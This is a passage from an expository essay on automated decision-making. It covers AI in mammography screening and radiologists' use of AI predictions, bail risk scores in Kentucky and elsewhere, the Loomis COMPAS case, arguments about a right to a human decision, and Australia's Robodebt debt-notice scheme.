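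AI raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. Screening caught 338 of roughly 420 cancers with AI and 262 of roughly 355 without it. Those totals include about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, estimated from the interval cancer rates.

The trial was limited to one AI product and sixteen radiologists at a single unit. The radiologists received the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it's impossible to tell which of these led them to find the extra cancers. The software never read scans alone, so the trial can't show how many results would have changed without the remaining radiologist.

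### One reader or two

The Capital Region of Denmark has made a similar change in its ordinary screening programme. The main goal, according to Vejborg (2026), is to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. In the region's own comparison, the version of Transpara used in MASAI caught 69.7 per cent of cancers, compared with 70.8 per cent for radiologists, and gave slightly fewer false alarms. Workload could fall by about a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

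In a study of 55,581 women, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested software as a substitute for the second reader, according to the trade site AuntMinnie. The hospital then adopted AI in its screening. The department's head physician said her colleagues had previously worked evenings and weekends to clear the queue, Healthcare in Europe reports.

A binding national guideline requires two radiologists in Germany's mammography screening programme to read each scan independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 sites that added AI to this procedure. The software could help either radiologist, but the guideline still required both to read each scan.

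American practices normally use one reader, so the MASAI rule would save them almost nothing. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, concedes this in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*. With one reader, the remaining savings come from reading faster or from leaving some scans to the software alone, a use that American regulators have not cleared.

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, radiologists read only about a third of the breast scans and software cleared the rest as low risk, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Workload fell by 63.6 per cent and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026). But recalls rose 14.8 per cent, which exceeded the trial's limit. The increase came from conventional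 mammograms, while recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of the scan.

Software replaced human judgment for about two-thirds of the women in that trial, even though the clinics still employed radiologists. Kuhl, a radiologist in Aachen, told AuntMinnieEurope that software should interpret all screening mammograms and that radiologists should see only the positive ones.

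### Why AI predictions often fail to help radiologists

Outside screening, a radiologist more often sees an AI prediction and then makes up her own mind. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well this works with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

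The software, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the chance of assigning a higher probability of a condition to a patient who has it than to one who does not. The software scored 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions added useful information.

Even so, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the software's. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved their accuracy, but uncertain predictions reduced it, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

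Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a radiologist updates her opinion:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(her own odds)

Her own odds are those she would give without the AI. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if he did not. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 when the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to her own information. The radiologists' estimated values were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias (accepting a system's output without adequate checking).

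Suppose a radiologist sees a 20 per cent chance of disease, and the AI supplies new evidence that multiplies the odds by six. Her estimate should rise to 60 per cent, but with the estimated weights it rises to only 32 per cent. She underuses the evidence but still moves in the right direction, so automation neglect can't explain why AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse.

The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is based on the same image. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on an X-ray puts the patient's risk at 60 per cent. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 30 per cent. If it usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is disease, its estimate should lower hers. But because 30 per cent is well above the 10 per cent average, she takes it as further evidence of disease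 and, with the estimated weights, raises her estimate to about 67 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, weighing diagnostic errors against the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go either to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment. Better training might therefore make AI assistance the best option in more cases.

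This result is compatible with MASAI's. In the Swedish trial, the software determined how many radiologists would read a scan, and the radiologists had instructions for handling the highest scores, so they had less need to work out how much the software's assessment added to their own. They also used a different product on a different task, so the comparison can't show that the workflow alone caused the different results.

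### When people and AI do better together

The radiologists' difficulty fits a wider pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect estimates from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone, to test for complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together outperform either one.

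On average, the combinations of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a bit less than a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, so this average does not mean that AI made people worse.

According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did best where people already outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. One plausible reason is that someone better than the software can more easily tell when it is wrong. If so, improvements in AI since 2023 will have reduced the number of tasks where a human adviser or reviewer helps.

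Newer medical research gives more reason for optimism about combining human and AI opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. Accuracy improved when one AI model was added to a group of people or a person was added to a group of models.

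That method pools separate diagnoses, so no doctor has to decide how far to trust the AI. But the doctor's opinion becomes one input to a formula, and she may not have the last word. Agarwal and colleagues warn that doctors who know a machine will combine their estimates with its own might start reporting them strategically.

### How jurors assign blame

A radiologist in a hospital also has to think about lawsuits, which weren't a concern in Agarwal's experiment with past patients' cases. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

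Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They considered a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. One version of each case left out AI. The others varied in whether the AI had spotted the problem and whether the jurors knew how often it made mistakes.

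Jurors were more likely to blame the radiologist if the software had found what she missed. AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that 72.9 per cent judged against her in that situation. One of the researchers, Michael Bernstein, said that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. Jurors blamed her less when they were given the software's error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A flag is weaker evidence of carelessness if the software often raises false alarms.

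*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment with 282 participants. Jurors sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the images only once, with AI, than if she had read them twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off, since a second reading takes longer but reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit. Liability would give practices a reason to use the slower procedure, in which the radiologist forms her own view before the software can influence it.

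Legal liability could also make a radiologist less willing to disagree with the AI. If she correctly overrules it, she rarely has to defend herself in court. If she is wrong, there may be a record, because some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. That record helps a patient prove that somebody missed her cancer, but it also gives the radiologist a reason to accept flags she thinks are mistaken. She would keep her job and formal authority while using less of her own judgment.

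These were hypothetical cases, and a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also point out that in some countries court-appointed experts decide liability, so evidence about American jurors may not apply there.

### How much capability explains

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because software cannot do all of their work. No scan-reading product can carry out a biopsy or discuss treatment with a surgeon. The software in Agarwal's experiment also lacked the clinical history that made radiologists more accurate. But that gap was partly institutional, because privacy law and logistics make such records hard to obtain for training. A newer system with access to them might close it.

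The software's capability explains much less of the difference between countries. The Swedish trial used the software to cut screen readings by 44 per cent, but a clinic with one reader per scan could not have made that cut with the same version without leaving scans unread. The difference comes from an older decision about how many doctors should read each mammogram. Earlier studies had found 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers among scans with the top risk score. Accuracy still mattered, because removing the second reader from most scans would have been much riskier if those cancers had been spread evenly across the scores.

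The evidence about accountability is weaker. The juror experiments suggest how liability could change how radiologists use AI, but none involved a hospital deciding whether to keep a human reader. Medicare's payment rule would keep American doctors reading scans even if patients could not sue. If Medicare started paying for scans that no doctor had read, hospitals would have to weigh a radiologist's salary against the cost of the cancers she might have caught, and the effect of liability would be much easier to see.

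## Bail: the same risk scores under different rules for judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home, and on what conditions. Often the defendant has to post money bail before the jail releases him. The law's aims are to get him back to court and to protect the public until then. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

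Many judges see a risk score before they decide on bail. Kentucky is a good place to study how such a score affects human judgment, because in 2011 the state changed what judges had to do with its score without changing the score itself.

### How Kentucky calculated risk

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve questions, much simpler than the software that reads mammograms. State officials had fitted it to past cases to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The table below lists the points used from March 2011 to mid-2013, with a hypothetical defendant in the last column.

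| Risk factor | Points | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 0 |
| Warrant for, or record of, failing to appear in a criminal case | 2 | 0 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
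| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 | 0 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The man in the example is at moderate risk, but he would be at high risk if his current charge were a Class C felony. A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the case. The judge heard the risk level but not the score, so defendants with 6 and 13 points were both presented as moderate risk. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

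The score is only a prediction. Someone still has to decide how much risk justifies the chance of jailing a person who hasn't been convicted, and until June 2011 each judge made that decision.

### What a default recommendation changed

In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required the phone call to include the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for every defendant at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for the rest. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk".

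About 90 per cent of defendants qualified for the lenient bail recommendation, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that the cut-off would have been below 4 points, instead of below 14, if it had matched the judges' existing habits. The legislature had applied its own judgment about acceptable risk to a formula already in use.

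Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of that rise could have come from judges starting to use a score they had previously ignored. She therefore compared defendants just either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who were almost equally risky. After the law, defendants who scored 13 got lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those who scored 14. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because "moderate" already sounded better than "high" and fewer of the defendants who scored 13 had felony records. She estimates that the recommendation added the other 6.2 percentage points. Allowing for the roughly 20 per cent of earlier cases in which judges hadn't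 used the risk level puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient bail for these borderline defendants.

Why would judges change their decisions if they had learned nothing new about the defendants? Albright's answer is blame. In her model a judge sets money bail if

*q* × *D* < *p* × *M*

where *q* is the chance that money bail leaves the defendant in jail, *D* is what jailing him costs the judge in criticism, *p* is the chance of misconduct if the judge releases him without money bail, and *M* is the blame the judge would then face. Suppose *q* is 50 per cent, *p* is 10 per cent, *D* is 1 and *M* is 8. The left side is 0.5 and the right side 0.8, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and *M* falls to 4, the right side drops to 0.4 and the defendant goes home. His risk is 10 per cent in both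 cases.

The data fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges may instead have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Some anecdotes support Albright's account, though. New York judges facing bail reform routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man freed on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

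A recommendation can also push towards detention. Albright cites a study of US immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half after their risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Politicians can also discourage leniency without changing any tool. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, which told the attorney general to list places that had largely given up money bail for certain crimes, so that federal agencies could consider withdrawing funding from those places.

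### Judges drifted back

Kentucky's law increased the number of lenient bail decisions much more than it reduced the number of people in jail. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. One reason for the small increase is that some defendants who no longer had to post money bail would have been able to pay it and been released anyway.

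Stevenson's larger study of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), covered more than a million cases and found that even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat. The score had not changed enough to explain the judges' reversal, and the law did not penalise judges who kept citing "flight risk".

The retreat wasn't uniform either. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it, although the recommendation was the same for everyone in the group. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average.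 The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the new gap arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends.

*State Laws on RATs*, a guide to American laws on risk assessment tools, lists a later Kentucky bill amending the 2011 law to clarify that courts should consider the risk score along with other specified factors.

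### Could an algorithm do better alone?

Judges often depart from recommendations, so it matters whether their decisions are better than an algorithm's. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases to test how well it could choose whom to release. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 per cent without more crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

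Comparing the algorithm's decisions with a judge's is difficult because, when the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court. The judge might have noticed something worrying in person that the defendant's records didn't show.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The researchers know what happened to all 900 defendants the lenient judge released. They can remove the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and compare missed court dates among the remaining 800 with those among the strict judge's 800, without guessing any defendant's outcome.

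This works only for making a lenient judge stricter. To estimate how many more people an algorithm could safely release, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released defendants with similar records. The evidence for the 42 per cent figure is therefore weaker than the evidence that an algorithm can rank defendants better than judges do.

The missing outcomes are a problem for accountability as well as for statistics. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. A defendant who stays in jail can ask for another bail hearing, but he cannot prove that he would have turned up for trial. Judges therefore answer mainly for mistaken releases, which gives them a reason to be too harsh.

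### Which judges improve on the score?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had a risk score and often overrode it. A judge might override the score only because she thinks the city should release more people, which reflects her values rather than her skill at predicting misconduct. To separate the two, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those 70 with the rate they estimated for the 70 defendants with the lowest scores.

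On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override.

The better judges were similar to the weaker ones in age, politics and experience, though much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who seemed similar. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often. The weaker judges gave too much weight to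 an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before competitive partisan elections, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed throughout, so public scrutiny did not make judges better at choosing when to override the recommendations. Voters can punish judges, which gives judges a reason to follow the score to avoid blame, but voters know no better than judges which overrides are wise.

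Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested the effect of a score more directly, in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors, and showed it to the judge in about half of the cases. Showing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did next. There were hints that it made decisions gentler for women and harsher for men with high scores.

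In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also found that letting the score decide alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The score would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. A language model, now an old one, also did worse than the judge.

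This seems to contradict the results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but the studies used different tools and define a good decision differently. Angelova and colleagues fix the release rate, so a score can't be penalized for being too strict, whereas the Dane County study counted excessive strictness as an error. A score may rank people well even if its recommendations use a bad cut-off. That would also explain why the people who choose the cut-off, such as Kentucky's legislators, matter so much.

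In the mid-Atlantic city, human discretion protected the public and defendants from the algorithm's mistakes only when a case reached one of the few skilled judges. For most people it added another source of error, so the common belief that discretion protects people needs qualifying. A court could let its best judges override the score and require the rest to follow it, but it would first have to measure how well each judge decides, and elected judges are unlikely to agree to this.

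Stevenson and Doleac's later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), describes an important exception. When sentencing in Virginia, judges often went easier on young offenders than the risk score suggested. Many people think the young are less to blame for what they do, and a judge may legitimately weigh blame at sentencing. Risk scores don't measure blame, and young people do reoffend more, so this leniency looks like a mistake if it is tested only as prediction. Bail law lets judges consider little besides risk, which makes bail an unusually favourable setting for algorithms.

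### What Eric Loomis could not inspect

The leading American court decision on risk scores also came from a sentencing case. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included his ratings from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which were high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the ratings and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

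Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could see his scores and check the answers that went into them. He could not see how COMPAS weighed those answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that it can't be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise him. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

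- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores describe groups of similar offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual
- the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it against Wisconsin's population
- some studies have asked whether it rates minority offenders as high risk too often
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing

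The warnings may make a judge more sceptical, but they give a defendant little help in challenging his score. If COMPAS had put too much weight on one of Loomis's answers, neither he nor the judge could have discovered it. A Kentucky defendant who had the checklist could add up his own points and see that seven of them came from his pending case. If that case had ended a month earlier, he would know to dispute those seven points.

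The limit on how judges use the score is also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but Albright's results suggest that people respond to a recommendation even when it contains no new information, and a judge can't easily tell how he would have decided without it.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have made COMPAS much more accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) matched its accuracy with a formula that used only a person's age and number of past convictions.

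### Is there a right to a human decision?

Loomis wanted a sentence that didn't depend on a secret formula. Some people would go further and say a machine should never decide such a case, even if it made fewer mistakes than a judge. European law partly supports this view, as the section on Uber drivers explains.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a person make the decision, and finds that none justifies it. The first is accuracy, but machines are sometimes more accurate than people. The others are that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that a machine's decision may not be reasoned enough or specific enough to the person, and that automated decisions could harm people other than the one concerned. Human decisions often lack the same qualities. For example, a judge who settles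 bail in a few minutes by phone hardly listens to the defendant.

Huq proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of 100 people to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk of missing court, about 20 do. Huq's meaning also covers due process, privacy and discrimination. Statistical calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling defendants apart. Calibration also depends on what the model predicts. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a model can predict arrests there correctly and still overstate how much crime its residents commit.

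Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision is better suited to predicting risk than to judging how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky could set the cut-off at 4 points or at 14 using the same well-calibrated score, and that choice affects far more people than a small gain in accuracy would. A defendant whose risk was estimated perfectly could still have a fair complaint about the cut-off the state chose.

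The arguments from dignity don't depend on accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to the same judgment themselves. A judge, unlike a model, can imagine being arrested and can one day face another judge. Someone who finds this persuasive may accept a somewhat higher error rate to keep judgment reversible in this way, though the mid-Atlantic figures give an idea of the harm involved, about 2.4 more cases of misconduct per 100 defendants.

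Other arguments concern responsibility. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Bail is a decision about freedom, but human oversight could mean that a judge decides every case or that officials answer for a system that decides most of them. A judge's signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility. If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges released more people because having a recommendation meant they wouldn't bear all the blame.

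One compromise would be to let courts release people on a score alone but never jail them on that basis. Defendants below the cut-off would go home without a hearing, and a judge would have to see everyone else in person and give reasons for any detention. A nervous judge could then no longer jail a low-risk defendant because of someone else's crime. However, skilled judges could no longer detain a dangerous person with a low score, and the victim of someone released this way might also feel entitled to a person who answers for the decision.

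## Robodebt: automated debt notices in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used automated data matching to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government had taken welfare officials out of most cases, so they rarely had the chance to overrule the system, whereas Kentucky's judges could set a recommendation aside by giving a two-word reason.

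A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated the scheme and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of that overview.

Robodebt used almost no AI. Its central calculation was simple division, so improvements in software can't explain why it replaced human judgment.

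### From a data match to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to the department, while employers tell the tax office what they pay each worker. The department had compared the two sets of records for years, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

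Robodebt kept the comparison but changed what followed:

1. The system compared employers' figures with recipients' declarations. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.
2. The department sent each recipient a letter telling her to go online and explain the difference.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. This is income averaging.
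4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit she had received that fortnight, the system counted an overpayment. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
5. The department took the money from her current benefit or demanded repayments. It could also send debt collectors and take her tax refund.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing.

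To see what this does to her benefit, assume a simplified rule under which she gets $600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. (All amounts in this section are Australian dollars.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $600 |
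| Benefit due if the average were true | none claimed | $200 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment reaches $5,200, and the penalty raises her debt to $5,720. She owes nothing.

Averaging would have been harmless if she had earned the same amount all year, or if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, because the system would then have put no earnings in her months on benefit. But employers only had to report the financial year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, since the academic and tax years don't coincide.

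### Who had to prove what

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making recipients find evidence that they owed nothing, where previously an officer had to find evidence of a debt. In its letters, the department could ask about earnings from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and others wouldn't help.

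The department sent its letters to the last address it had, which was often out of date for people who had left benefits years before. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would settle most cases. By 27 January 2017, according to the Royal Commission, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system. Some of them had logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual earnings without being warned how the system would use the figure.

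Robodebt replaced human judgment even though the technology had not become more capable. Officers had used the same kind of data match to decide which files to examine more closely. The department then chose to treat a match as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise.

The government automated debt notices mainly to save money. It expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The savings fell short. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

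Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to legal scholar Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). The government had to refund or cancel $1.751 billion, including $746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. Some had paid because they had no way to prove they didn't owe the money, or couldn't face trying. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting on people who first heard of their debt from a collector, and on a young man's suicide, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

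### Why winning an appeal changed nothing for anyone else

After an internal review by the department, recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent, free for welfare cases and able to decide the matter afresh. Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, and he made four more such rulings that year.

Other members agreed with him. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114, but the Royal Commission found that the tribunal hadn't considered the relevant law in those cases.

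When the department lost at the tribunal, it followed the ruling in that person's case, usually by gathering evidence of their actual earnings, but it kept averaging everyone else's. The law required officials to take due account of relevant tribunal decisions, and they could appeal to the tribunal's second tier if they disagreed. Second-tier cases were public, but first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the rulings. By not appealing, the department avoided both a binding defeat and bad publicity. The official in charge of its internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

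A woman with a false debt could get notice, a fresh decision and a full remedy, but the next person with the same kind of debt had to start from the beginning. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the wrong decisions reached the tribunal. The average debt was about $2,200, so even if every appeal had succeeded, the department would have given up only about $1.10 for each debt it raised, enough to pay an officer for a minute or two. Nobody has shown that officials made this calculation, and it leaves out the cost of handling appeals, but it suggests that individual appeals put little financial pressure on a system that makes the same mistake at scale.

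### Warnings that stayed inside the government

Officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law, because benefits had to follow actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

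The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, had a chance to expose this in 2017. The Department of Social Services first gave his office a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had changed since then. His April 2017 report accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

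The Ombudsman met much of Bovens's definition of a forum because he could ask questions and publish a verdict. But he depended on the departments for the facts, and his mistaken verdict probably protected the scheme better than no investigation would have.

In August 2018, a law firm hired by Social Services concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised.

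### What the courts achieved

Two Federal Court cases finally forced a change. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence, hoping to bring it to zero and end the case before a judge could rule. A former manager told the Royal Commission that the department still considered averaging valid. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the Commissioner asked him why, in that case, it hadn't defended the method in court.

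The Masterton case led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged data. Shortly afterwards, it formally settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to a court declaration consistent with the Solicitor-General's advice.

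Amato's case achieved more than hundreds of tribunal wins because the court's declaration was public and concerned the method itself, so the department couldn't just correct her file and keep using the method.

Getting everyone's money back took a class action, a single claim covering many people, which recipients filed on the day of the November announcement. It covered all the money the department had collected through averaging, whereas an earlier appeal by one woman had concerned only her own debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose against the argument that it had kept money it had no right to, and the government then promised refunds.

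The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and paid about $112 million in compensation in 2022. SBS explains that the settlement did not account for evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 registered claimants will share this amount, or an average of $3,800 each.

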